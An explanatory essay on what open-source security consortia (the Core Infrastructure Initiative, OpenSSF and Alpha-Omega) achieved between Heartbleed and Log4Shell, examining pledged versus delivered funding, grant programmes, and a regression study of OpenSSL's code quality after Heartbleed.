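# What Open-Source Security Consortia Achieved, from Heartbleed to Log4j

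## Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the consortia that followed

Anyone may read, use and change the code of open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of it, and companies build their products on it. Since 2014 technology companies have pooled money and staff in consortia to make this shared code more secure. The three main ones are the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) of 2014, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) of 2020, and Alpha-Omega, a grant fund that dates from 2022. All three developed around the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects for its member companies. Two bugs frame their history, Heartbleed in April 2014 and Log4Shell in December 2021. Did the consortia raise the baseline, meaning the level of security practice that ordinary projects meet? The answer is newly useful in 2026 because companies have formed similar coalitions around AI agents,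 which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

### How much rests on how few

Developers usually build programs on libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions, and most libraries need other libraries. Anything a program needs in order to run is one of its dependencies. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* counts 719 dependencies for Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs. A maintainer, the person who decides what goes into a project and fixes its faults, may look after one of them in the evenings without knowing that Airflow needs it.

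Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*, valued companies' use of open-source code at $8.8 trillion, with a range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. They estimated its supply-side value, roughly the cost of writing the widely used code again, at $4.15 billion, according to the abstract reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). The range is too wide to give a reliable exact ratio, but even its low end is some 600 times the cost of the code. They also attributed 96% of the value in use to 5% of open-source developers, about 3,000 people. A census of popular packages that the Linux Foundation published with Harvard researchers in 2022 found a similar concentration. In one dataset, 136 developers had written more than 80% of the lines added to the top 50 packages.

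Companies put little of the value they get from open-source code back into it because of what economists call the free-rider problem. The code is free to use, and one company's use leaves just as much for everybody else, so a company gets the full benefit whether or not it helps pay for the upkeep. Suppose a security review of a library costs $150,000 and would spare each of its 10,000 corporate users $100 in expected losses. Together the users would gain $1 million, but no single user will spend $150,000 to save $100, so the review does not happen. Security probably suffers more from this than features do, because a successful review, unlike a new feature, gives the company that paid for it nothing visible.

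The Linux Foundation (2014) reported that OpenSSL, the most popular open-source encryption library, used to receive about $2,000 a year in donations. Open-source projects are short of more than money. Matteo Collina, who helps to steer the JavaScript project Node.js, complained a decade later of "companies that rely on it but contribute little", although Collina was writing in Alpha-Omega's annual report as a grateful recipient of its money.

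A consortium addresses the problem by splitting the cost. In the example above, $15 from each user would cover the review. Companies still have an incentive to stay out, since one that pays nothing gets the same reviewed library. Members so need some other motive, such as reputation, a say in how the money is spent, or fear of the next bug. That fear is strongest just after a disaster, which is a reason to expect funding to rise after each one and then fall.

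### What the two bugs let an attacker do

Heartbleed was a programming mistake in OpenSSL's version of TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS has a "heartbeat" feature, in which one computer sends a short message and its length, and the other sends the message back to show that the connection is still alive. OpenSSL never checked the stated length against the message. An attacker could send a single byte, label it as 64 kilobytes, and receive that byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, the US government's alert from US-CERT, warned that an attacker could repeat the attack until they obtained the secrets they wanted. These might be passwords, private messages, or the secret key with which a site proves its identity. Anyone with the key could impersonate the site and, in most cases, decrypt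 traffic recorded earlier.

Engineers at the security company Codenomicon, who found Heartbleed independently of Neel Mehta at Google, tested it on their own servers. On *The Heartbleed Bug*, a web page for the public, they wrote that they had stolen their own keys, passwords and business documents without leaving a trace. Released versions of OpenSSL had contained the faulty code since March 2012. The fix came out on 7 April 2014, the day the bug became public, but after installing it, site owners still had to revoke their keys, obtain new certificates and ask users to change passwords. The engineers said they did not know whether anyone had exploited the bug during those two years.

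Log4Shell let attackers run their own code on a victim's machine, whereas Heartbleed only let them read its memory. Java programs use the Log4j library to write logs, which are records of what a program does. In July 2013 Log4j's volunteer maintainers accepted a contributor's feature that let it look up data through a Java directory service. As an unintended result, if a log message contained an address written in a certain form, Log4j would load whatever it found there. Programs constantly log what strangers type, such as user names and search terms, so an attacker only had to enter the address of a hostile server in that form and wait for the program to log it. The program would then fetch the attacker's code and run it.

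An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind Log4j. On 9 December, before Apache had released a fix, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat, and Apache rushed out a fix the next day. Five days after the disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. Defenders' worst problem was finding Log4j, the US Cyber Safety Review Board explained in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Developers had put the library inside thousands of other packages, nobody had a list of its users, and many organisations did not know they were using it. Even learning which libraries companies commonly rely on takes research. For their third census, the Linux Foundation and Harvard gathered more than 12 million observations at over ten thousand companies, according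 to *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study* (2024).

The Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, also concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the risks of the directory feature could have caught the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers had no resources for one. This is an example of the free-rider problem, though the argument relies partly on hindsight, because in 2013 nobody knew which feature, in which of many thousands of libraries, needed such a review.

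### From the CII to Alpha-Omega

Of these consortia, the CII was most clearly a response to an incident. The Linux Foundation announced it on 24 April 2014, 17 days after Heartbleed became public, and named the bug as the reason. Twelve companies backed it from the start, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Intel and Amazon Web Services. The Linux Foundation (2014) reported that Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce had joined by 29 May. A steering committee of members set the priorities, and an advisory board of outsiders, including the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security writer Bruce Schneier, suggested projects that needed help. The committee began with OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step. The CII's declared aim was to identify projects that needed help in advance instead of raising money after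 each crisis.

The Linux Foundation launched OpenSSF on 3 August 2020 with the announcement *Technology and Enterprise Leaders Combine Efforts to Improve Open Source Security*. The new body merged the CII with a coalition that the code-hosting company GitHub had started in 2019, and no single bug prompted its creation. GitHub, Google, IBM, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, NCC Group, Red Hat and the nonprofit OWASP Foundation had seats on the first board. Within three months the CII's census, developer survey and badge scheme were moving to OpenSSF, according to its *Open Source Security Foundation Announces Education Courses and Participation Initiatives* (2020). Grants had provided most of the CII's funding, whereas OpenSSF was to rely on membership dues and contributions to particular projects, according to a Linux Foundation statement summarised in Vumetric's *Linux Foundation rolls bunch of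 overlapping groups into one* (2020).

OpenSSF produced little in its first year. In October 2021, two months before Log4Shell was disclosed, its members committed $10 million. Brian Behlendorf, its general manager, told EnterpriseAI that the work had had no formal funding until then (*Major Tech, Financial Companies Pony Up $10M to Help Drive U.S. Cybersecurity*, 2021). The Linux Foundation presented the money as a response to President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity (*Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments*, 2021).

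Log4Shell then spurred OpenSSF's growth. On 13 January 2022 the White House brought together officials and companies to discuss open-source security (White House, 2022). By 1 March another 20 organisations had joined OpenSSF, which linked the momentum to recent security incidents (OpenSSF, 2022). In May more than 90 executives from 37 companies attended a second summit, where OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation released a ten-point plan.

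A Governing Board leads OpenSSF, a Technical Advisory Council oversees the technical work and awards its funding, and working groups do the work. At the end of 2025, OpenSSF had 117 member organisations and 10 working groups, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Of the 20 people on its board, 15 came from individual companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, three represented the general members, one the associate members, and one the wider community of security specialists. Maintainers as a group had no seat.

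Alpha-Omega began on 1 February 2022, about two months after Log4Shell, and OpenSSF (2022) cited both the Log4j scramble and the White House meeting in the announcement. Log4Shell doesn't fully explain the project, because Google had promised the White House that it would fund open-source security foundations before the bug came to light. Google and Microsoft provided the initial funding, and Amazon became a funder later. The plan had two parts. Under "Alpha", security experts would work directly with the maintainers of the most critical projects. Under "Omega", automated tools would look for flaws in at least 10,000 widely used projects, and analysts would sort the findings. Alpha-Omega is formally an associated project of OpenSSF, but it has its own leadership team, made up of one person each from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, plus a co-founder who has since left Google. The team made all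 its significant decisions unanimously up to the end of 2024.

### The instruments

The CII started with money for people and reviews. OpenSSF added cheaper things that can reach thousands of projects at once.

| Instrument | How it works | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money to a project, or to the foundation behind it, for a stated task | A review of FreeBSD's code and development process | Alpha-Omega |
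| Paid staff | A salary, so that somebody can work on a project full time | Two core developers for OpenSSL | Linux Foundation |
| Audit | Outside experts examine a project's code for a fee | The Open Crypto Audit Project's review of OpenSSL | Linux Foundation |
| Badge | A project certifies that it meets a list of development practices | The Best Practices Badge, which the CII started | Linux Foundation |
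| Tool | Software checks or protects many projects automatically | Scorecard, which rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10 | Linux Foundation |
| Training | Courses teach developers to write safer code | Three free courses on the edX platform | OpenSSF |
| Standard | A document lists what secure development requires | SLSA, a ladder of protections for the software supply chain | Linux Foundation |

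An audit examines one project in depth and is expensive. A badge costs the consortium almost nothing per project, but it depends on the maintainer's spare time and honesty. No single method suits every flaw. Codenomicon's engineers found Heartbleed while improving a testing tool. Apache's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security testing would not have caught Log4Shell, though an extensive audit might have. Training might have kept the flaw out of Log4j altogether.

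### Four things that "it worked" can mean

An output is work that a consortium does, such as a grant, an audit or a course. An outcome is a change in security. OpenSSF's annual figures for 2025 consist mostly of outputs, such as more than 20,000 code repositories scanned and nearly 20,000 enrolments in its courses. Outputs can grow without improving security, for example if the courses attract people who already write careful code. Saying that a consortium "worked" can mean any of the following.

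1. Money arrived. Companies paid what they had pledged, and it reached the projects. Accounts can settle this, but they contain no information about the code.
2. Practices spread. More projects review changes before accepting them, say, or protect maintainers' accounts with a second login step. Outsiders can count much of this automatically. A project may still adopt a practice on paper only.
3. Flaws were found and fixed. Each fix is a real gain, but the totals are hard to read. A jump in the number of CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, can come from a more careful search or from worse code, and nobody can count the flaws that remain.
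4. Harm fell. Attackers broke into fewer systems, or did less damage there. This is what the spending is for, and it is the hardest to observe. Heartbleed attacks left nothing in the logs. For Log4Shell the Board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals and still could not find an authoritative source on how often attackers had succeeded, partly because many organisations did not collect the information.

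Under each of these meanings, the consortium's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. That difference is hard to isolate after a famous bug. The publicity that brought twelve companies into the CII could also have led researchers, donors and corporate engineers to help OpenSSL independently, and their work would appear in the same figures.

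## Money pledged, money spent and work delivered

It is fairly easy to check whether the CII received the money pledged to it. This is harder to check for OpenSSF's large 2022 plan, because companies pledged a mixture of cash, staff and services, and OpenSSF has reported its later spending under different headings.

### The CII's $5.5 million

The CII's founding members each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The Los Angeles Times' *After Heartbleed, tech giants team up to fund open-source projects* (2014) reported a dozen companies and a total of at least $3.9 million. Twelve pledges come to only $3.6 million, and the other $300,000 is probably from Qualcomm, which Digital Trends' *Facebook, Microsoft, Google, and peers pledge support for OpenSSL* lists as a thirteenth member. By the first round of grants, five more companies had joined and the CII had raised $5.4 million, according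 to eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*. This total equals eighteen pledges at the standard rate.

Kerner (2015), in *Linux Foundation's CII Continues to Fund Open-Source Security Efforts*, reported a slightly higher total the following February, citing Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director. Zemlin said the CII had about $5.5 million over three years and had allocated roughly half. The total comes to about $1.8 million a year. OpenSSF later budgeted $300,000 a year for each full-time professional, and at that rate the CII could have employed about six people to look after all the neglected software it was considering.

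The table lists the main grants. The Linux Foundation announced the earliest in May 2014 and the last three together in June 2015 (Linux Foundation, 2015).

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | No figure announced | Two full-time core developers |
| Open Crypto Audit Project | No figure announced | An audit of OpenSSL's code |
| Network Time Protocol and OpenSSH | No figure announced | Support for developers and code audits |
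| GnuPG, which encrypts email and verifies software packages | $60,000 | The work of Werner Koch, its main developer |
| Reproducible Builds | $200,000 | Letting anyone check that a program matches its published source code |
| The Fuzzing Project | $60,000 | Finding bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding programs large numbers of malformed inputs |
| TIS Interpreter | $192,000 | A tool that finds bugs in OpenSSL without raising false alarms |

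The four grants with announced amounts total $512,000, less than a tenth of what the CII raised. The largest grants probably went to recipients whose amounts were not announced, since one of them, OpenSSL, received enough to pay two people full time.

The June 2015 grants were for work that could help many projects at once. Most people download a program in compiled form and cannot tell whether it matches the source code that reviewers have read. An attacker who controls the machine that compiles it can add malicious code. If anyone can compile the same source and get a bit-for-bit identical file, tampering becomes visible. Compilers prevent this by writing details such as the time and the order of files into the result. The $200,000 paid two developers of Debian, a version of Linux, to remove these variations from thousands of programs.

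The GnuPG case is a small test of how much the CII added. The CII committed $60,000 to Koch in January 2015. On 5 February the news organisation ProPublica reported on his money troubles, and within days individual donors had responded with 120,000 euros, about twice the CII's grant. Facebook and Stripe offered support too, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. But a news story raises money only once, whereas the CII renewed its GnuPG grant later that year, along with its grants for OpenSSL, OpenSSH and the time protocol. OpenForum Europe, a think tank, similarly said that the donations OpenSSL received after Heartbleed were likely to dry up without regular campaigning.

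The CII's clearest failure was in funding time-synchronization software. It supported both the Network Time Protocol project and NTPsec, a breakaway version started by developers hostile to the original. The funding seems to have done little to relieve the shortage of money and staff, and it left two rival projects instead of one, according to Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*. The CII renewed neither grant for 2017. It did renew its grant to Reproducible Builds, according to the Linux Foundation, and OpenSSL's developers told the CII that its money had got them out of "a firefighting mode".

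### A $150 million plan and $30 million in pledges

OpenSSF's proposed budget after Log4Shell was almost thirty times larger. *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan*, from the May 2022 summit, sets out ten streams of work, estimated to cost $68.4 million in the first year and $79.5 million in the second. Small teams of experts drew up the streams in a few weeks, and OpenSSF put the margin of error at perhaps 50% either way.

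The second-year total also excludes a one-off $10 million to extend software signing after the first year, which is in the plan but not in its summary table, and one stream has no second-year price. A full count would come to nearly $160 million. Most of the cost is salaries, except for audits, which are assumed to cost $200,000 each. Increasing the number of audits from 50 in the first year to 200 in the second raises that stream's cost from $11 million to $42 million.

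Six companies (Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware) pledged over $30 million on the day, according to Linux Foundation (2022). That is a fifth of the budget. Whiting (2022), in *Open Source Software Security*, reported that Amazon Web Services promised $10 million plus engineering time, Microsoft $5 million, Google a team of engineers to work with maintainers, and Intel an increase in its support by "double digit percentages". The cash sums cover only half of the $30 million. In a September 2025 review of the whole effort, the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive described the pledges as services, infrastructure and personnel, which are harder to count than cash and easier to withdraw quietly.

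OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega sort their spending by their own categories, not by the plan's streams, so the money column below includes only grants whose purpose clearly fits a stream. It also leaves out what the companies spent on their own engineers, so the true figures are higher.

| Stream and first-year budget | Target | Money that fits the stream | What exists | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
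| Education, $4.5M | Secure-coding courses and certificates for all developers | No separate figure | Free courses, with nearly 20,000 enrolments in 2025 | GitHub alone counted 83 million developers in 2022 |
| Risk dashboard, $3.5M | One public dashboard for the top 10,000 components | No separate figure | Scorecard, and a Criticality Score for 500,000 projects | OpenSSF's headline figures for 2025 include no single dashboard |
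| Digital signatures, $13M | Signing by 1,000 of the top 10,000 projects | Part of the $663,248 that OpenSSF awarded in 2025 | Sigstore, a free signing service, with 14 to 15 million identities a month by September 2025 | One project may use many identities, so the count cannot test the target |
| Memory-safe languages, $5.5M | Rewriting critical parts in languages, such as Rust, that rule out Heartbleed-type errors | Alpha-Omega gave $530,000 in 2023 | Rustls, an alternative to OpenSSL, and support for Rust in the Linux kernel | Many of Amazon's rewrites found few users, according to Cybersecurity Dive |
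| Emergency team, $2.75M | Experts on call, for up to 30 emergencies in the first year | No separate figure | Apparently nothing comparable by the end of 2024 | Alpha-Omega listed creating a similar group among its goals for 2025 |
| Scanning, $15M | Tools and expert help for the top 10,000 projects | Alpha-Omega gave $50,000 in 2023 and made two more grants in 2024 | Scans of over 9,000 packages in 2024, with 75 bugs reported | Alpha-Omega did not get projects to adopt better practices at scale |
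| Audits, $11M | 50 in the first year, then 200 a year | Alpha-Omega spent $626,500 in 2024 | More than 60 "audits and engagements" in 2025 | Well under 200 a year |
| Data sharing, $1.85M | Pooled usage data, to identify critical components | No separate figure | The third Harvard census, of 2024 | Alpha-Omega doubts that anyone can rank projects finely |
| Software bills of materials, $3.2M | A list of ingredients for every program | Part of a salary at the Python Software Foundation | Lists for Python's own releases, and an OpenSSF guide to using them | Developers often still don't know where their code comes from |
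| Build systems and registries, $8.1M | Better security at the ten most critical | Alpha-Omega spent $662,400 in 2024 | Publishing without stored passwords on PyPI, npm, NuGet and Rust's registry | Unfinished, according to Cybersecurity Dive |

The streams that got furthest are the ones in which a few central services could make the change for everybody. A new feature in PyPI or npm, the public registries from which developers download Python and JavaScript packages, reaches every project that publishes there. The scanning stream instead needed thousands of separate maintainers to act. Alpha-Omega reported that maintainers of smaller projects would be reluctant to take on "even more work", and that many were already working nights and weekends. It concluded that adding money "isn't a quick fix". OpenSSF had warned in the 2022 plan that schemes placing extra burdens on developers would struggle.

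The shortfall on the emergency team is harder to excuse. The team was among the cheapest items, required nothing from maintainers until they needed help, and directly addressed what had gone wrong with Log4j.

### What became of the pledges

Aeva Black ran the open-source security programme at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for two years. Black told Cybersecurity Dive that the companies' commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised", and blamed generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the summit, and around that time several of the companies began moving developers from open-source security to AI products. By 2025, most of the Microsoft specialists Black had worked with, first as a colleague and then from CISA, had gone to AI teams. These moves hurt OpenSSF's plan because it had hoped to save on salaries by borrowing staff from member companies,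 and so depended on their goodwill.

Black was unusually well placed to judge Microsoft but knew less directly about the other companies. Microsoft did not dispute the account but said it remained deeply involved, and Google said it was still investing substantial resources. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services said the company was spending more than it had just after Log4Shell, although some investments had not worked out as hoped. These statements are compatible with Black's, because a company can raise its grants and still withdraw its engineers, and Amazon's record is not evidence about Microsoft's. Neither the companies nor their critics gave a figure for how much of the $30 million never arrived, so the amount is unknown.

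The government retreated as well. The Biden administration promised $11 million for open-source security in August 2024, but Black said the promise was not being kept. According to Cybersecurity Dive, cuts at CISA under President Trump and the departure of its specialists had nearly ended the agency's open-source work by September 2025. CISA said it remained "laser-focused" on open-source security. The loss of the agency's work may have mattered more than the $11 million because, by Black's account, pressure from CISA had helped engineers inside the companies persuade their employers to keep their commitments.

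OpenSSF's own budget for technical projects was far smaller than the plan's. OpenSSF reported that its Technical Advisory Council gave $100,000 to five proposals in 2024 and $663,248 to fourteen in 2025. Six of the fourteen concerned SLSA, a framework of increasing levels of supply-chain protection. With Alpha-Omega's grants added, the 2025 total is about $6.5 million, or about 8% of the plan's second-year budget.

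### Alpha-Omega's grants

Alpha-Omega is the only part of this system whose payouts have grown steadily. It says it gave ten grants worth over $2.8 million to eight organisations in 2023. The average it published, just over $350,000, is actually per organisation; the average per grant is about $280,000. In 2024 it made 20 grants worth $4,548,900 to 15 organisations, and more than 91% of its sponsors' donations that year went to the recipients. In 2025 it put $5.8 million into 14 projects.

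The grants did not shrink as the fear of Log4Shell faded, at least through 2025. They rose by more than 60% from 2023 to 2024. The two years are not strictly comparable, because in 2024 Alpha-Omega began counting each grant in the year the recipient used the money rather than the year it paid the money out. That change is unlikely to account for so large a rise, though. Companies do seem to have become less willing to lend people, which is a bigger sacrifice for them than a grant when they want the same people for AI.

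The totals are harder to reconcile. Alpha-Omega reported nearly $8.6 million in grants from its start through the end of 2024, and the $5.8 million for 2025 brings that to about $14.4 million. In March 2026, however, the Linux Foundation (2026) put the total at over $20 million, in more than 70 grants. Some of the difference of more than $5.6 million could be money promised for 2026, which the new method would leave out of the yearly figures, but the Linux Foundation published no breakdown.

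In 2024 most of the money, $2.86 million or 63%, went to security staff, with 15% going to package registries, 14% to audits and repairs, and 9% to experiments. None of the Mobilization Plan's ten streams closely matches paying a resident security engineer at a foundation, so the funders' largest expense was one the plan had hardly considered.

The case for funding salaried engineers is that they can finish jobs that volunteers leave half done. Mila Zhou, in *Open Source Security*, gives the example of PyPI, which had offered two-factor login since 2019, though few developers used it. Then Alpha-Omega paid for a security engineer, Mike Fiedler, who ran a phased rollout and a large information campaign. Everyone who publishes a package on PyPI now uses two-factor login. Zhou manages open-source funding at AWS, a sponsor of Alpha-Omega, and has an obvious interest in the story. But the four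 years of low uptake before the rollout are better evidence of what would have happened without the post than most grants can offer. PyPI could also require two-factor login because it controls the accounts, and the same salary might achieve much less at a project without that control.

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage together. The seven funders count as five companies, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google. AWS's $2.5 million share went to Alpha-Omega. The Linux Foundation did not say how the two bodies would divide the rest, or over how many years. The total was more than twice what Alpha-Omega granted in all of 2025.

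The money was a response to new alarm about AI tools, which had become so good at finding flaws that maintainers could not keep up with the reports. Zhou wrote that AI had found thousands of vulnerabilities in open-source code within a few months, and that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of them. Reports to curl, a program that moves data across networks and runs on about thirty billion devices, were arriving four to five times as fast as two years earlier. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that curl would stop taking vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, except from customers with a support contract.

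Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said in the announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem. OpenSSF (2026) agreed, and said it would help maintainers process the reports. Several of the donors make the AI models that produce such reports. Their donations partly make up for the work their products create for volunteers, and are easier to justify on that ground than as generosity.

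### Small sums beside the value of the code

Open-source code makes up 70% to 90% of a typical piece of software, according to industry estimates that OpenSSF quoted in its plan. None of the funders has published what that code is worth to its own products, but their donations can be roughly compared with its value to all companies. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou put that value at $2.6 trillion in their lowest estimate and $8.8 trillion in their middle one. If the donors of March 2026 together get only 1% of the lowest figure, or $26 billion, their $12.5 million is about five cents for every $100 of benefit. If they get 1% of the middle figure, it is under a cent and a half.

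A ratio like this shows that the funders could afford far more, but not that they should pay it, because the benefit of using the code is different from the benefit of making it safer. A grant buys a lower chance of another bug like Heartbleed. To price that, a company would need to know how often such bugs occur, what they cost, and how much a given audit or salary reduces the risk. Nobody had good numbers for these in 2022, and the consortia have not produced them since.

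The companies also spend their own money on open-source security. In an informal poll in 2022, OpenSSF's stakeholders reported spending over $110 million and employing nearly a hundred full-time staff who worked only on open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation. That is more than $1 million per employee, so much of the money must have gone to things other than pay. Intel claimed to have invested over $250 million in five years, or about $50 million a year, which is nearly half of the poll's total. The definitions behind these figures are evidently loose. But if the true figure is even a third of $110 million, the members' own spending was several times Alpha-Omega's budget in any year up to 2025. Engineers paid by a member company, rather than by a consortium, could therefore easily be responsible for better security in a popular project.

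### After the grant ends

Alpha-Omega intends its grants to start work that others will continue to fund, and there are some signs that this is happening. It reported that by the end of 2023 the Rust Foundation and the Eclipse Foundation had both included security in their annual budgets, and that the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public body, was investing in the same field. The Rust Foundation had relied on three part-time volunteers who could only react to problems, and it used the grant to hire two full-time engineers.

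It is less clear that these posts would survive without Alpha-Omega. For 2025 it aimed for a third of the organisations it supports to find security funding from at least one other source, which implies that most had none. It called the way to self-funded security staff "a long one". The CII's renewals and the end of its timekeeping grants are on the public record, so whether funding continued is one of the few results that outsiders can check without relying on the consortium's own assessment.

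OpenSSF listed 52 fixed vulnerabilities and five new fuzzing set-ups for 2025 under the heading "Measurable Security Uplift", but a count of fixes does not show how many flaws remain. Its figure for "audits and engagements" combines full reviews with lighter work. OpenSSF reported that six of the audits Alpha-Omega had recently approved were major and twenty were rapid. Alpha-Omega aimed to confirm "improved security outcomes" in 2025, using follow-up assessments, monthly reports and check-ins as evidence. Its numerical target was for each recipient to meet at least 70% of the objectives in its grant agreement, which measures whether recipients did what they had agreed to do.

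In its 2022 Mobilization Plan, OpenSSF identified better measures of its work. It invited academics to help it count the data breaches and fines avoided, the downtime saved by avoiding rushed upgrades, and the fall in insurance payouts and premiums. None of its headline figures for 2025 measures any of these.

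## OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL seems to be the only CII grantee that a researcher has studied both before and after its funding. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, followed its code, contributors and reported flaws to the end of 2019 and concluded that it had made "tremendous improvements to code quality and security" after Heartbleed. Most of those improvements look real, but it is less clear how much credit the CII deserves, because Walden measured the effect of Heartbleed, which brought OpenSSL much besides the CII's money.

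### A project that nobody had time to maintain

OpenSSL had more income than the famous $2,000 a year in donations. The foundation behind the project also sold support contracts and consulting, although its revenue had never passed $1 million in a year, according to a post by its "money guy", Steve Marquess, quoted in *economics of free software* (2014). That work gave the developers an income but took time they needed to maintain the code. Salz (2017), a developer who joined the team after Heartbleed, listed the need for consulting income among the causes of OpenSSL's decline, along with code that took a long time to learn and too little effort to build a community.

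Sources differ on how many people worked on OpenSSL. Walden wrote that it had no full-time developer. Marquess counted one, according to CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, and OpenForum Europe described a team of 11 with ten volunteers. *OpenSSL after Heartbleed* reports a talk in which Salz and a colleague, Tim Hudson, said there were basically two developers, who barely earned enough to live on. These figures are probably compatible, because a team list can be long while two people do nearly all the work, and someone who lives on OpenSSL consulting may or may not count as full-time.

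By April 2014, OpenSSL users had filed almost 1,500 issues that nobody had dealt with. OpenSSL had no policy for handling vulnerabilities and no release plan, and it still supported a version from 2005. Coverity Scan, a free service that checks open-source code for errors, first scanned OpenSSL in 2006. The developers stopped mentioning its results in their change notes in January 2009 and started again on 5 May 2014, four weeks after Heartbleed. OpenSSL's *Security advisory list (txt)* has no entry for the 14 months before the Heartbleed advisory.

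The CII paid for two full-time developers for three years and for an audit. OpenSSL (2023) called this a "short-term interim measure" but said it was extremely grateful for it. The CII also supported the team's first face-to-face meeting, in October 2014, where members drafted a release strategy, a security policy and a coding style guide, which the project had lacked for almost 16 years. Donations jumped after Heartbleed and paid for two more full-time developers. By December the team had 15 members, four of them paid full-time, still fewer than the half-dozen full-time people Marquess had said OpenSSL needed.

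### How Walden measured the change

Walden used a regression discontinuity design, which is a way of estimating sudden jumps. In the classic case, students who score above a cutoff in an exam win a scholarship. Students one mark above the line hardly differ from students one mark below it, so if later results jump exactly at the line, the scholarship is the likely cause. Walden replaced the exam score with time. The months before a cutoff date give a trend, the researcher assumes that this trend would have continued, and any break at the cutoff counts as the effect of what happened then. Walden's equation, with its terms grouped so that the old trend comes first and the break second, is

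$$y_t = \left[\alpha + \beta_1 (t - c)\right] + D_t \left[\tau + \beta_2 (t - c)\right] + \epsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the measure of interest in month $t$, and $c$ is the cutoff month. $D_t$ is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on, so the second bracket applies only from the cutoff month on. $\alpha$ is the level the old trend reaches at the cutoff, and $\tau$ is the size of the jump there. $\beta_1$ is the old trend's monthly slope, $\beta_2$ is the change in slope, and $\epsilon_t$ is the difference between $y_t$ and the straight line for that month.

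For commits, which are recorded changes to the code, Walden set $c$ at April 2014, used the 50 months on each side, and estimated $\alpha$ = 46.2, $\tau$ = 122.4, $\beta_1$ = −0.23 and $\beta_2$ = 1.90. On the old trend, OpenSSL would have had about 46 commits in April 2014, while the new trend starts at 46.2 + 122.4, or about 169. A year later, the old trend would have fallen to 46.2 − 0.23 × 12, or about 43, and the new one would have risen to 168.6 + 1.67 × 12, or about 189. The estimated effect after a year is therefore about 145 extra commits a month.

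Of these estimates, only the jump is well supported. Neither slope estimate differs clearly from zero. The jump has a standard error of 31, which gives a 95% range of roughly 60 to 185 extra commits a month. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because commits come in bursts and a standard regression treats each month as independent. Still, the raw totals also show a large increase. Contributors made 11,905 commits in the 197 months before Heartbleed, about 60 a month, and 13,238 in the 68 months after it, about 195 a month.

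### Smaller code, more tests, more contributors

For the code, Walden chose a later cutoff, February 2015, with a window of 25 months on each side. The team had spent the time since Heartbleed recruiting, writing policies and planning, and began making the big changes to the code that month.

| Measure | Level before | Jump at the cutoff | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits a month | 46 | +122 | April 2014 |
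| People contributing in a month | 7 | +14 | April 2014 |
| Statements of code | 113,341 | −12,260 | February 2015 |
| Source files | 941 | −91 | February 2015 |
| Deepest nesting of conditions inside conditions | 13 levels | −6 | February 2015 |
| Cyclomatic complexity (independent paths through the code) | 8.5 | −0.6 | February 2015 |
| Index of inconsistent formatting | 57 | −53 | February 2015 |

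The rows with the largest changes are the least informative about security. In early February 2015 the team reformatted the whole code base to fit its new style guide, which accounts for the fall in the formatting index and the drop in the deepest nesting. Reformatting makes code easier to review, which probably helps in the long run, but it doesn't fix any bugs.

The deletions are better evidence. In the 25 months after Heartbleed, developers made 126 commits whose only file changes were deletions, removing 315 C source and header files. These included support for obsolete computers, abandoned demonstration programs and SSLv2, an old protocol that had exposed sites to the DROWN attack. Deleting the files also removed any flaws they contained. Version 1.1.0, from August 2016, was the only major release smaller than its predecessor. Version 1.1.1, which added a new edition of the TLS protocol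 in 2018, was the largest up to then at 116,486 statements. Complexity still kept falling through 2019, and the formatting index had risen back only to 7.

Testing also improved. The version of OpenSSL current at the time of Heartbleed had 42 unit tests, each checking one small part of the program, and version 1.1.1 had 152. (Walden also gives 47 for the older version. The two figures may come from its first and last releases.) The tests ran 54.6% of the code in 2016 and 64.2% in 2019. By early 2026 they ran about 70%, according to *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed* (Ericson, 2026), a talk by the OpenSSL Foundation's communities manager, who still considered that too low.

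From July 2014 a core team member had to approve every change, and from 2017 two people had to. An audience member at Ericson's talk said the Heartbleed code had been added at about 11.30 on New Year's Eve. Ericson thought the hour hadn't helped, and that having so few people available to read new code was a risk in itself.

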